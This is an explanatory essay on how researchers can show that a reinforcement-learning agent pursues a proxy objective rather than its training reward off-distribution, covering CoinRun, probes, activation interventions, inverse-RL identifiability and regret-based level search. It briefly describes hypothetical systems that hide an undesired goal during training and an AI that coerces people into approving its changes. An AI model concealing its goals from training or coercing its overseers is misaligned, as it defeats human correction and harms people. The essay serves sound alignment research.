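# Showing that an agent's internal objective differs from its training reward outside the training distribution

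## What has to be shown

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act in an environment and reinforcing whatever behaviour earns a numerical reward. Once training ends, the agent acts without the reward. Any goal it then pursues depends on what training left in its neural network, and that goal may match the reward only in the kinds of situation that training contained. Anyone who claims to have found such a mismatch has to show something about both the agent's behaviour and the inside of its network, and it is easy to show one and assume the other.

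The standard example comes from CoinRun, a platform video game in which software generates each level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore earned the same reward, so training scores could not show which one an agent had learned. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

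### Reward, proxy and two kinds of failure

The training reward is the reward function used in training, as written, including the values it would give in situations the agent never encountered. In CoinRun, this function gives a reward of 10 for a coin in the middle of a level, just as it does for a coin at the end, although no training level had a coin in the middle. Such a level is off-distribution, meaning that training produced levels of its kind very rarely or never. "Go right" is a proxy objective because it matches the training reward in training situations but can differ from it elsewhere.

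An agent can score badly outside the training distribution for two reasons. In goal misgeneralization, it keeps its skills but pursues something other than the training reward. In a capability failure, it can no longer pursue any goal competently. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show both in a single agent, which was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to do so by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it, steering well around obstacles while collecting repeated penalties. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map.

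Both failures differ from a badly chosen reward. An agent whose goal has misgeneralized scores poorly on the training reward itself, whereas an agent that exploits a badly chosen reward scores highly on it while doing something its designers did not want.

Langosco and colleagues make the distinction formal by comparing two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. Either the trajectory came from an "agent" that pursues some reward function $R$, or it came from a "device", a fixed rule $d$ for acting that has no objective behind it:

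$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} \eta_{\text{agt}}(R)\,p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} \eta_{\text{dev}}(d)\,p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)$$

The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each reward function or rule is before the behaviour is observed. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. The researchers computed both sums in a small gridworld. One policy reliably walked to the goal's former location and had a calculated probability of 0.9999 of being an agent. Another, which had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed, had a probability of 0.07. The method does not scale, as its inventors concede, because the sums become intractable in large environments and a sensible weighting over objectives is hard to write down.

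Shah and colleagues also require that the model still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they provisionally take to mean that a little tuning would get it to perform the task well. Suppose a CoinRun agent runs right because it can recognise a coin only beside the end wall. Its goal has misgeneralized by the first definition, but whether it has by the second depends on whether light retraining would quickly get it to pursue the coin again.

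### A correct reward leaves the objective open

The agent in CoinRun was correctly rewarded for collecting coins and for nothing else. The problem was that two different objectives fitted the training levels equally well. Shah and colleagues describe this more generally. Two settings of a network's parameters can both perform well on the training data but differ on the test data, and which one training produces depends on the model's built-in tendencies and on chance, such as the random starting values. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a similar lemma, that training in an environment ambiguous between goals may result in goal misgeneralization.

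*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximises expected reward, the usual aim, but not when training minimises the largest regret over all environments. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. Current regret-based methods do not always achieve this minimum, so the guarantee does not always apply to them, but they were more robust than the standard method in the paper's experiments.

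Agents often behave consistently even where training left their preferences open. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach a single coloured shape, or one shape and then another in a second stage, and then had each agent choose between pairs of objects. They gave every object a score for each agent and used the scores to predict the agent's choices in pairings they had held back. In 89.73% of cases, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, so the agents had a consistent ranking of objects even though training had not required one.

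Good training scores are therefore weak evidence about what an agent will pursue outside the training distribution, and the competence that produced those scores can make the outcome worse. The sphere-visiting agent scored lower by following the wrong bot than it would have by standing still. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an extreme case, in which two hypothetical advanced systems behave identically throughout training. One does what its designers intend, while the other has an undesired goal and understands enough to know that training would penalise it for showing this.

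### Looking inside the agent

A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into an action. In CoinRun, the policy is a neural network that takes in the pixels of the screen. Langosco and colleagues trained it with an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy and chooses the actions. The critic estimates how much reward the agent will collect from the current situation onwards, and the training algorithm uses those estimates to calculate whether the actor's choices turned out better or worse than expected. The actor and critic learned different proxies in CoinRun, so the critic's estimates are not reliable evidence of the objective behind the agent's actions.

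Activations are the numbers a network computes internally for a given input. The activations of one layer form a vector $h$. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train on these vectors to predict a property of the situation, such as whether the coin is to the agent's left. A probe is one kind of readout, a procedure that turns activations into a statement about what the network represents.

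An activation intervention goes the other way and changes the activations while the network runs. In the simplest form, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field, researchers replace $h$ with

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is a direction in the space of activations and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The direction can come from the weights of a trained probe, or from subtracting the average activations that go with one behaviour from the average that go with another.

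### Internally represented goals

To look for an objective with these tools, researchers need some idea of what would count as one. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) offer a definition in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*: a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes, which are its goals.

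The definition is easiest to apply to an agent with a built-in planner. PlaNet, for example, estimates the current state and generates many possible action sequences. It uses a learned model of the environment to predict where each sequence would lead, then adds up the reward that a second learned model assigns to the predicted results. If the second model has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes, those representations are the agent's goals, and researchers know which component to examine.

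Most of the agents in this literature, including CoinRun's, are model-free, which means that training adjusts a network that maps observations to actions, with no built-in planner. Such a network could still represent outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly in its weights and activations. Ngo and colleagues call the extent to which existing networks do so an important open question. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has since provided fairly strong evidence of planning in an agent that pushes boxes around a puzzle. The researchers used directions from trained probes to force the agent to form and carry out particular plans. In one set of tests, on the third of the network's layers, this worked 98.8% of the time, against 27.8% with directions from randomly initialised probes. But evidence that an agent plans does not establish which outcome it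 favours, because the same evidence would appear in an agent whose plans served the training reward perfectly.

The definition also allows a policy to have several goals at once, only some of which match what its designers want. An objective that researchers claim to have found in a specific part or direction of the network may therefore be one of several influences on the agent's behavior.

### Why the agent need not be an optimizer

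Much of the early discussion concerned a more specific possibility, that the trained network is itself an optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. A neural network that training has turned into such a system is a learned optimizer, for which the paper coined the term mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses in its search is its mesa-objective. The paper distinguishes this from the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from perfect knowledge of what the system does.

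Whether something is an optimizer depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, and an observer could describe that as its goal, but the cap runs no search itself and is only the result of its designer's search.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate a mismatch with an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. If the agent is then placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it might head for the red objects. An agent that compares possible routes by how much red they lead to would do this. So would a network that detects red and steers towards it without comparing routes. Both are cases of goal misgeneralization, but only the first is a learned optimizer. This is why Langosco and colleagues can demonstrate goal misgeneralization and still write that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization".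 Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without requiring any internal representation of a goal. A system can also be a learned optimizer without showing goal misgeneralization, since it might search with exactly the right objective.

Showing that an agent's internal objective differs from its training reward requires showing that something in the network represents that internal objective and drives the behaviour. This is a stronger claim than goal misgeneralization, but weaker than the claim that the network is a learned optimizer, which would also require the network to search over plans.

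### Five conditions

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that the field has no established methodology for reliably attributing goals to agents. But the claim that an agent's internal objective differs from its training reward outside the training distribution can be divided into five conditions, each of which rules out a different rival explanation.

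| Condition | What would meet it in CoinRun | Rival explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Researchers locate an objective in the network. | They find a direction in the activations that represents the right-hand end as the place to reach. | The goal exists only in an observer's description of the behaviour. |
| 2. The located objective agrees with the training reward on training inputs. | Both favour heading right, because the coin lies there. | The agent never learned its task, and its training scores would already show as much. |
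| 3. Some input separates the two. | A level has its coin well away from the end. | The located objective is the training reward under another description. |
| 4. On that input the agent competently follows the located objective. | It dodges the enemies, passes the coin and reaches the end. | The agent has broken down and pursues nothing. |
| 5. Changing the located representation changes the behaviour as predicted. | Researchers edit the activations so that they represent a different target, and the agent goes there. | The readout picks up information that the network holds but does not use. |

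Two reward functions agree, in the sense of the second condition, when the same actions are best under both, even if the rewards themselves differ. Multiplying every reward in CoinRun by ten changes the function but leaves the best course of action the same everywhere. Langosco and colleagues borrow a distinction from inverse reinforcement learning, the practice of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Some pairs of reward functions differ only by a transformation of this kind, so no experiment on behaviour can distinguish them. Other pairs both fit the behaviour seen so far but would call for different actions in some other situation. The third condition requires a pair of the second kind and a situation that reveals the difference.

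The fourth condition requires competence because, as Arghal and colleagues stress, consistent failure at a task may reflect a lack of ability and reveal nothing about goals. But even skilled behaviour on a separating input does not establish what produced it. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe how experimenters address the same problem with rats by moving the water in a maze to a new location. If the rat, with minimal training, stops going to the old location, they take this as evidence that it represents the water as a goal. If it keeps going there, habit is the likelier explanation. An agent that runs past a relocated coin is rather like a rat that keeps going to the old location. It may represent the end of the level as a target, or it may have acquired a habit of running right, and these can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Barez and colleagues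 make the general point that two models with identical inputs and outputs may carry out radically different computations.

Probing a network is not enough to establish its internal objective, because a probe detects correlations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the method's basic limits. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, found mismatches in both directions between what probes can read and what the network uses. In the final layer, probes accurately read the count from the activations corresponding to the objects, but replacing those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a model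 that gives true-or-false answers. Deleting features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the output far more often than deleting the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

This is why the fifth condition is needed, and why it requires a prediction. Barez and colleagues warn that pushing activations along some direction may affect several features at once, or produce the desired behaviour through a pathway unrelated to the supposed mechanism. An agent that stops running to the right after an intervention may simply have stopped working. If the activations really represent a target, editing them to represent a different place should send the agent there by a sensible route, and it should still avoid enemies as skilfully as before.

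## Working out where two objectives recommend different actions

To show that an agent pursues something other than its training reward, researchers need a separating input, a situation in which the two recommend different actions. They can often find one before running anything, by writing down both objectives and working out what an agent pursuing each would do in a proposed situation. This requires knowing what the training reward would be in situations that never came up in training. Researchers can sometimes look this up in the code, but sometimes they have to decide it themselves.

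### The training reward in a new situation

In CoinRun, researchers can check the program to see which actions the training reward favors outside the training distribution. The program gives a reward if and only if the agent collects the coin, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes, so collecting a moved coin still earns the reward. An agent that runs past the coin misses a reward the program would have given, so "it diverged from the training reward" has a definite meaning.

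Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent usually went for the gem. This shows that it generalizes by colour, but does not by itself show that it diverged from its training reward. That reward was defined only for yellow lines, so whoever builds the test has to decide what each new object is worth. Choosing the gem diverges from the reward if the reward extends by shape, but not if it extends by colour. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization only on the condition that the agent was meant to collect lines.

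Rewards that come from people raise the same difficulty. *Pop quiz*, a post on the Alignment Forum, imagines an AI system that proposes changes to software and is rewarded whenever a programmer reviews and accepts one. During training the programmers always judge correctly. After deployment the system imprisons people and forces them to accept useless changes all day. If the training reward was "how useful a programmer judges the change to be", the system now scores badly and its goal has misgeneralized. If the reward was "a programmer accepts the change", the system scores very well and the reward is at fault. Everything that happened in training fits both descriptions, so whether the failure counts as goal misgeneralization depends on which hypothetical reward one assumes. The post adds that CoinRun avoids this problem because its reward is a program.

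How far the new situation is from the old one also matters. *Outer vs inner misalignment*, another post from the same community, points out that a reward is easy to extend when an agent trained to play Go against a program faces a human opponent, but may have many reasonable extensions when an agent moves from simulation to the real world. It lists human evaluation among the rewards that extend fairly well, whereas *Pop quiz* uses human evaluation as its hard case. Both can be right, because human raters will give a verdict on almost anything, but their verdict depends on the question and the conditions under which they answer.

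A commenter on *Pop quiz* accepts that researchers can often query the reward function or ask the raters, but argues that it is silly to classify a network's failures by a reward that training never used, because that reward had no causal influence on the network. The premise is correct, so off-distribution rewards cannot explain why an agent turned out as it did. But a claim of divergence compares what the agent pursues with what the function would reward, and that comparison needs only a defined function. Where researchers have to extend the function by hand, they should write down the extension before the test, so that they cannot later pick one that turns the agent's behaviour into a divergence.

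The designer's intent is a separate standard from both the training reward and the agent's internal objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as an observation about what its designer wants, to be interpreted in the context for which the designer wrote it. A designer who had certain kinds of terrain in mind may never have considered another, but the reward function still returns a value for it. An agent can therefore diverge from the written reward and still do what its designer would have wanted, or follow the reward and do damage.

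### Three objectives in a corridor

An agent starts in cell 5 of a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 10. It takes 20 steps, each time moving one cell left or right or staying where it is. It might be pursuing the coin, the wall or the right-hand end, and each of these objectives gives a reward of 1 for every step that the agent finishes on the target cell. In the training levels, the coin and the wall are both at cell 10, which is also the right-hand end. An agent with any of the three objectives walks right, arrives on the fifth step and stays, so it scores 16 under all three. More training levels of this kind would therefore not distinguish the objectives.

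Now suppose a researcher puts the coin at cell 7. An agent pursuing the coin arrives on the second step and stays, for a coin return of 19. An agent pursuing the end steps on the coin once as it passes, for a coin return of 1. The returns distinguish the two agents, but a record of only whether each agent touched the coin would not. In CoinRun, even the return can fail to distinguish them, because touching the coin ends the episode, and an agent that hits the coin while running for the end gets the full reward. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would hit it by accident, and used that rate as a baseline.

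To test whether the agent seeks the wall or the end, the researcher can put the coin at cell 2 and the wall at cell 8, and let the agent walk through the wall. Moving the coin to cell 7 does not distinguish these two objectives.

| Level | Agent's objective | Final cell | Coin return | Wall return | End return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: coin and wall at 10 | Any of the three | 10 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
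| Coin at 7, wall at 10 | Coin | 7 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin at 7, wall at 10 | Wall or end | 10 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Coin at 2, passable wall at 8 | Coin | 2 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin at 2, passable wall at 8 | Wall | 8 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Coin at 2, passable wall at 8 | End | 10 | 0 | 1 | 16 |

One run in the last level distinguishes all three objectives. The agent's first step shows whether it is pursuing the coin, and its fourth shows whether it is pursuing the wall or the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues used a passable wall in CoinRun for the same reason.

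The objectives recommend different actions only at some points in a level. With the coin at cell 7, all three recommend going right from cells 5 and 6, and they differ only once the agent is standing on the coin. Some inputs also separate the objectives better than others. A coin at cell 9 would separate them, but the rival agents would finish only one cell apart, so an agent that stopped slightly off target could be mistaken for either.

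Sometimes an agent's own competence leads it into a situation where two objectives recommend different actions. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a gridworld where collecting an apple gives a reward of 1 and colliding with a monster gives a reward of -1. Shields give no reward, but each one destroys a monster that runs into it. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present, so "collect shields first" and "collect shields first while there are monsters" led to much the same actions. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, after which only apples were worth collecting. It kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, though less consistently than an agent that always preferred shields would have. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on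 200-step episodes. The reward function already covered situations without monsters, but the 25-step agent had seen too few of them in training.

A test like the corridor one can distinguish only between objectives that someone thought to list. For example, an agent that ends up at cell 10 in the last level might be trying to reach the end of the corridor or cell 10 itself, and only a corridor of a different length would show which.

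### Every reward that fits the behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning offers a way to start without a list. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who can choose the environments in which to watch an agent. An environment $E$ consists of a set of $d$ states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, by which a reward shrinks for every step of delay. The agent follows a policy $\pi$ that is optimal for some unknown reward $R$, which gives each state a number. The rewards that fit the behaviour form the set

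$$K(E,\pi)=\{R : (P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0 \ \text{for every action } a,\ \ R_{\min}\le R(s)\le R_{\max}\}$$

$P_a$ is the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent takes action $a$, and $P_\pi$ is the matrix when it follows its policy $\pi$. The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the expected discounted reward from each state onwards if the agent follows $\pi$. Multiplying this by $P_a$ gives the expectation after one step of action $a$, and multiplying it by $P_\pi$ gives the expectation after one step of the policy's choice. The inequality therefore requires that the agent could not do better in any state by swapping its chosen action for another.

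After several experiments, the remaining candidate rewards are those that belong to all of these sets, so a new environment can eliminate candidates but never add any.

Langosco and colleagues took their distinction between two kinds of ambiguity from Amin and Singh. Representational unidentifiability occurs when rewards differ only in their units or by a constant. Rescaling removes it, for example by turning $(1,2,3,4)$ into $(0,\tfrac13,\tfrac23,1)$. Experimental unidentifiability occurs when rewards still differ after rescaling but all fit the behaviour seen so far, and more experiments can remove it. Amin and Singh prove that two rewards recommend the same actions in every possible environment only if they are identical after rescaling. Any two rewards that still differ after rescaling therefore recommend different actions in some environment, although an experimenter can test this only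 if they can build that environment.

For example, an agent might take the shortest route to a location x in a maze. Either only x is rewarding, or another location, y, carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever it lies on a shortest route. In this example, moving the walls reveals that y is rewarding too, and a further layout shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. Such experiments can measure how strongly an agent favours one target over another, which matters for networks that may pursue several goals at once.

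In this formalism a reward depends only on the state, so for "be at the coin" to count as a reward in the corridor, the state has to record the positions of the agent, the coin and the wall. That makes 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 states. Training can visit at most the 11 in which the coin and the wall are both at cell 10, so the behaviour seen in training does not directly constrain the other 1,320.

### How many experiments it takes

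If the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere, surprisingly few experiments are enough. Amin and Singh begin by pairing up the states. In each pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other takes it to the partner state, so its choice shows which of the two it values more. A single experiment tests all the pairs together and halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar procedure finds the worst state. The experimenter then offers the agent, in every remaining state $s$, a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. If the agent gambles, then

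$$\alpha R_{\min} + (1-\alpha)R_{\max} \ge R(s)$$

and if it stays, the inequality points the other way. Adjusting $\alpha$ by halves brings the experimenter as close to $R(s)$ as desired, again for all states at once. The whole procedure takes on the order of $\log(d/\epsilon)$ experiments to determine the rescaled reward to within $\epsilon$. For 1,024 states and a precision of about a thousandth, that comes to roughly 30.

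Amin and Singh call this degree of control unrealistic. When the experimenter has to choose from a limited stock of environments, they recommend a greedy rule:

$$E_i=\arg\max_{E}\ \min_{R\in K(\mathcal{E})}\ \min_{\pi\in \mathrm{OPT}(E,R)}\big[f(\mathcal{E}\cup(E,\pi))-f(\mathcal{E})\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the list of experiments so far, $f$ is the volume of rewards that they have excluded, and $\mathrm{OPT}(E,R)$ is the set of policies that are optimal in $E$ for reward $R$. The rule picks the environment that excludes the most rewards when the agent behaves in the least informative way possible. With a short list of rival objectives, the volume is the number excluded. In the corridor, putting the coin at cell 7 might exclude only one objective, because the agent might go to cell 10. Putting the coin at cell 2 and a passable wall at cell 8 excludes two whatever the agent does, so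 the greedy rule would choose that level.

The greedy rule works well because an experiment never excludes more rewards late in the sequence than it would have earlier. Amin and Singh use this to prove that it needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments to come within a small margin of what the best possible strategy can guarantee.

Another test of greedy selection used simulated mazes of 10 by 10 cells, in which one cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The experimenter controlled only the walls. With a single maze, even the best of 100 random layouts left an error of more than 5 on the worst-estimated cell. After 25 rounds, greedy selection had reduced this to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. Greedy selection had reached that level by round 16, and the random methods appeared to have stopped improving.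 Even in mazes this small, the program only approximated the greedy rule, by comparing ten sampled mazes per round, and larger environments call for automated search.

These results assume that the agent acts optimally and that the observer knows how each environment works. A reward stays in $K(E,\pi)$ only if every choice the agent makes is optimal for it. Trained networks make mistakes, and a single mistake can rule out the reward that the agent actually pursues. The theory also assumes that one reward explains the agent's behaviour in every environment, which is part of what researchers want to find out. The cleanest results require the observer to see what the agent would do in every state. This is easier with networks than with mice, because a researcher can show a network any screen they can draw and record its response.

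### Indifference fits any behaviour

The observer can never rule out a constant reward, however many environments they try. If every state has the same reward $c$, the agent's expected return from any state is $c/(1-\gamma)$ whatever it does, so the left-hand side of the inequality is zero. A constant reward therefore belongs to $K(E,\pi)$ for every environment and every policy. This means that an agent indifferent to what happens may act exactly as an agent with a strong preference would.

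Amin and Singh define success so that an algorithm must recover the reward if it is not constant, and may output anything if it is. No algorithm could meet a stricter definition, because one guaranteed to recognise indifference would have to misjudge agents that have preferences. The method therefore assumes that the agent has a preference. In the corridor, an agent that walks to cell 10 in level after level could, on this theory, be indifferent between all the cells. Indifference is a poor explanation only because people expect an indifferent agent to wander about, which is an extra assumption.

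Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, build an assumption of this sort into their model. Their agent gains something from keeping its choices random, so it takes better actions more often but never takes any action with certainty. If its reward were constant, it would choose every action equally often, and any steady preference in its behaviour rules this out. Yet the reward remains far from determined. For a policy $\bar\pi$, Cao and colleagues show that one can choose any function $v$ of the states and find exactly one reward that has $v$ as its value function and $\bar\pi$ as its optimal policy:

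$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\bar\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\mathcal{T}(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')+v(s)$$

In this formula, $\lambda$ is the weight the agent puts on randomness, and $\mathcal{T}(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The value function is the total the agent can expect from each state onwards, and the policy does not determine it. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so $n$ remain undetermined, one for each state. An observer who sees only the agent's choices therefore cannot tell whether it prefers an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads.

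Cao and colleagues point out that some popular methods get around this by tacitly treating the agent as short-sighted, so the single reward they produce depends partly on that assumption. An observer can instead recover the reward, up to a constant, by watching the agent act optimally for the same reward under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Since an observer can't change the discount factor of a trained network, the practical option is to watch it in different environments.

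### When training behaviour rules out an action

Even on an input where two objectives recommend different actions, an agent's choice might reflect its beliefs rather than its objective. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an agent's behaviour in training reveals about what it will do after its environment changes. They assume that the agent chooses the action its world model predicts will best serve its objective, and that the observer can see how well the agent does by that objective. They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of each of its actions in the training environment.

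Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to make as many patients as possible healthy. Health also depends on blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1. Suppose the AI must now treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world, A and B, that agree on everything seen in training. Each has five equally common types of patient.

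| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Healthy in training under treatment 0 / 1 | Model A, pressure fixed at 1: treatment 0 / 1 | Model B, pressure fixed at 1: treatment 0 / 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
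| Share healthy | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

An AI that has learned model A will give the new patients treatment 1, and an AI that has learned model B will give them treatment 0. The two AIs have the same objective and were right about everything in training. The models differ only on patients of types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure in training was 0, so nobody saw how they would respond with a blood pressure of 1.

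Bellot and colleagues also give an exact condition for when training behaviour does rule out an action. If the AI has no other information about the patient, and a patient is either healthy ($Y=1$) or not ($Y=0$), the condition for ruling out action $d^*$ in favour of action $d$ after fixing blood pressure $Z$ at level $z$ simplifies to

$$P_d(Z=z,\,Y=1)+P_{d^*}(Z=z,\,Y=0)-1>0$$

The left-hand side is the smallest advantage of $d$ over $d^*$ in any admissible model. Patients who already had blood pressure $z$ show what would happen to people like them. For everyone else, $d$ always fails and $d^*$ always works in the least favourable model. In the example, treatment 1's guaranteed advantage is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4 and treatment 0's is 0 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both are negative, so neither treatment can be ruled out.

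No pattern of recoveries could have changed that, because each of the two probabilities is at most the share of patients who had blood pressure $z$ in training. That share was 40 per cent, so the sum could not have exceeded 0.8. Suppose instead that 90 per cent of patients had blood pressure 1, that treatment 1 left 80 per cent of all patients healthy with that blood pressure, and that treatment 0 left 60 per cent of all patients unhealthy with it. The guaranteed advantage of treatment 1 would be 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4, and an AI that met the assumptions would never choose treatment 0.

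The condition helps to decide whether an unexpected action is evidence of a different objective. If the agent takes an action that the condition rules out, at least one assumption must be false, and a different objective is one of the few remaining explanations. If the condition rules out nothing, every action is compatible with the original objective combined with some mistaken or merely different beliefs. As the new situation becomes rarer in training, the guaranteed advantage falls towards −1, its lowest possible value. CoinRun's training levels contained no displaced coins.

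More information can narrow the range. An agent grounded in several training environments is easier to predict than one grounded in a single environment. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent knows that something about a variable has changed, but not what, its training behaviour rules out nothing. Knowing part of the new situation may or may not be enough. When the medical AI moves to older patients, 90 per cent of whom have blood pressure 1, the researchers' bounds still leave both treatments possible.

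The analysis also covers an AI that pursues a proxy, its own notion of health $Y^*$, which the observer cannot see. The observer can predict nothing without some assumption about how $Y^*$ relates to true health $Y$. If the AI counts at least 90 per cent of healthy patients as healthy, the advantage is guaranteed to be at least −0.64 for treatment 1 and −0.82 for treatment 0. These bounds are weaker than the −0.4 and −0.8 for a known objective, but better than −1.

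In the corridor, an agent might want the coin but expect it to be at cell 10, where it always was in training. With the coin at cell 2, this agent first moves right, just like an agent that wants to reach the end. It reaches cell 10 on the fifth step and finds no coin, with 15 steps left. If it can learn from this and see where the coin is, it should turn round, reach cell 2 on step 13 and collect a coin return of 8, while an agent that wants the end has no reason to move. This check works only for agents with a memory, which rules out the feedforward networks that Langosco and colleagues used in CoinRun, because those respond only to the current screen.

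## Searching for separating situations in large environments

A researcher can check every arrangement of agent, coin and wall in a corridor of 11 cells. But a maze of 13 by 13 cells with randomly placed walls has more layouts than any computer could list, and a language model could have even more conversations. In environments this large, researchers have to search for separating inputs. The simplest search needs only a guess about which features matter. Other searches need a reward that a program can compute, a collection of new situations, or a readout of the agent's objective.

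### Changing one feature at a time

If several features always occurred together in training, a researcher can change one at a time, hold the rest fixed, and see which change alters the agent's behaviour most. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* includes a thorough version of this test. A mouse in a maze earns a reward for reaching cheese, which was in the top-left corner in most training levels. The researchers kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed, placed the cheese in 122 different cells, and mapped the agent's average return for each. The maps showed blind spots, where an otherwise robust agent did badly when the cheese was there. A test of only one new cheese position could have hit or missed a blind spot by chance.

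Moving an object does not always separate the objectives. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, no action earns any reward, so the training reward favours none of them. The method also depends on someone thinking of the right feature, and changing features one at a time can miss an agent that responds only to a combination. Ten features with two settings each allow 10 single changes but 1,024 combinations.

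### Searching for high regret

Where a program can compute the training reward, it can search for levels in which the agent earns much less than it could have. For an agent with policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$, this shortfall is the regret

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

where $V^R$ is the expected return under the training reward $R$. Searching for low returns instead would turn up mazes that nobody can solve, whereas regret in an unsolvable maze is zero. When the researchers trained agents against a program that picked levels for their low returns, the agents did not become competent in any levels.

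Regret-based environment design trains an agent on levels that an adversary program selects for high regret. In one version, prioritized level replay, the adversary generates a batch of levels, runs the agent on them, estimates its regret on each and keeps the levels with the highest estimates in a store of 4,096. In other rounds, the agent trains on levels from the store. Another version, ACCEL, also makes random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse, and keeps the edited levels if their regret is high. These methods are designed to produce better agents, but a researcher who wants to demonstrate a mismatch can run only the adversary's search, without training the agent further.

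The minimax-regret experiments used three maze environments and varied the share of separating levels in training from 0.001 to 10 per cent, with 0 and 100 per cent for comparison.

| Environment | Training reward | Proxy objective | Separating levels | Share at which standard training generalized correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese away from the corner | About 10% |
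| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests, each of which uses up a key | Collect keys as well as chests | 10 keys and 3 chests, where most training levels had 3 and 10 | About 10% |

Standard training needs this many separating levels because, when they are rare, pursuing the proxy lowers the average return very little. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent that ignores the cheese in 1 per cent of levels loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average return may therefore produce that agent.

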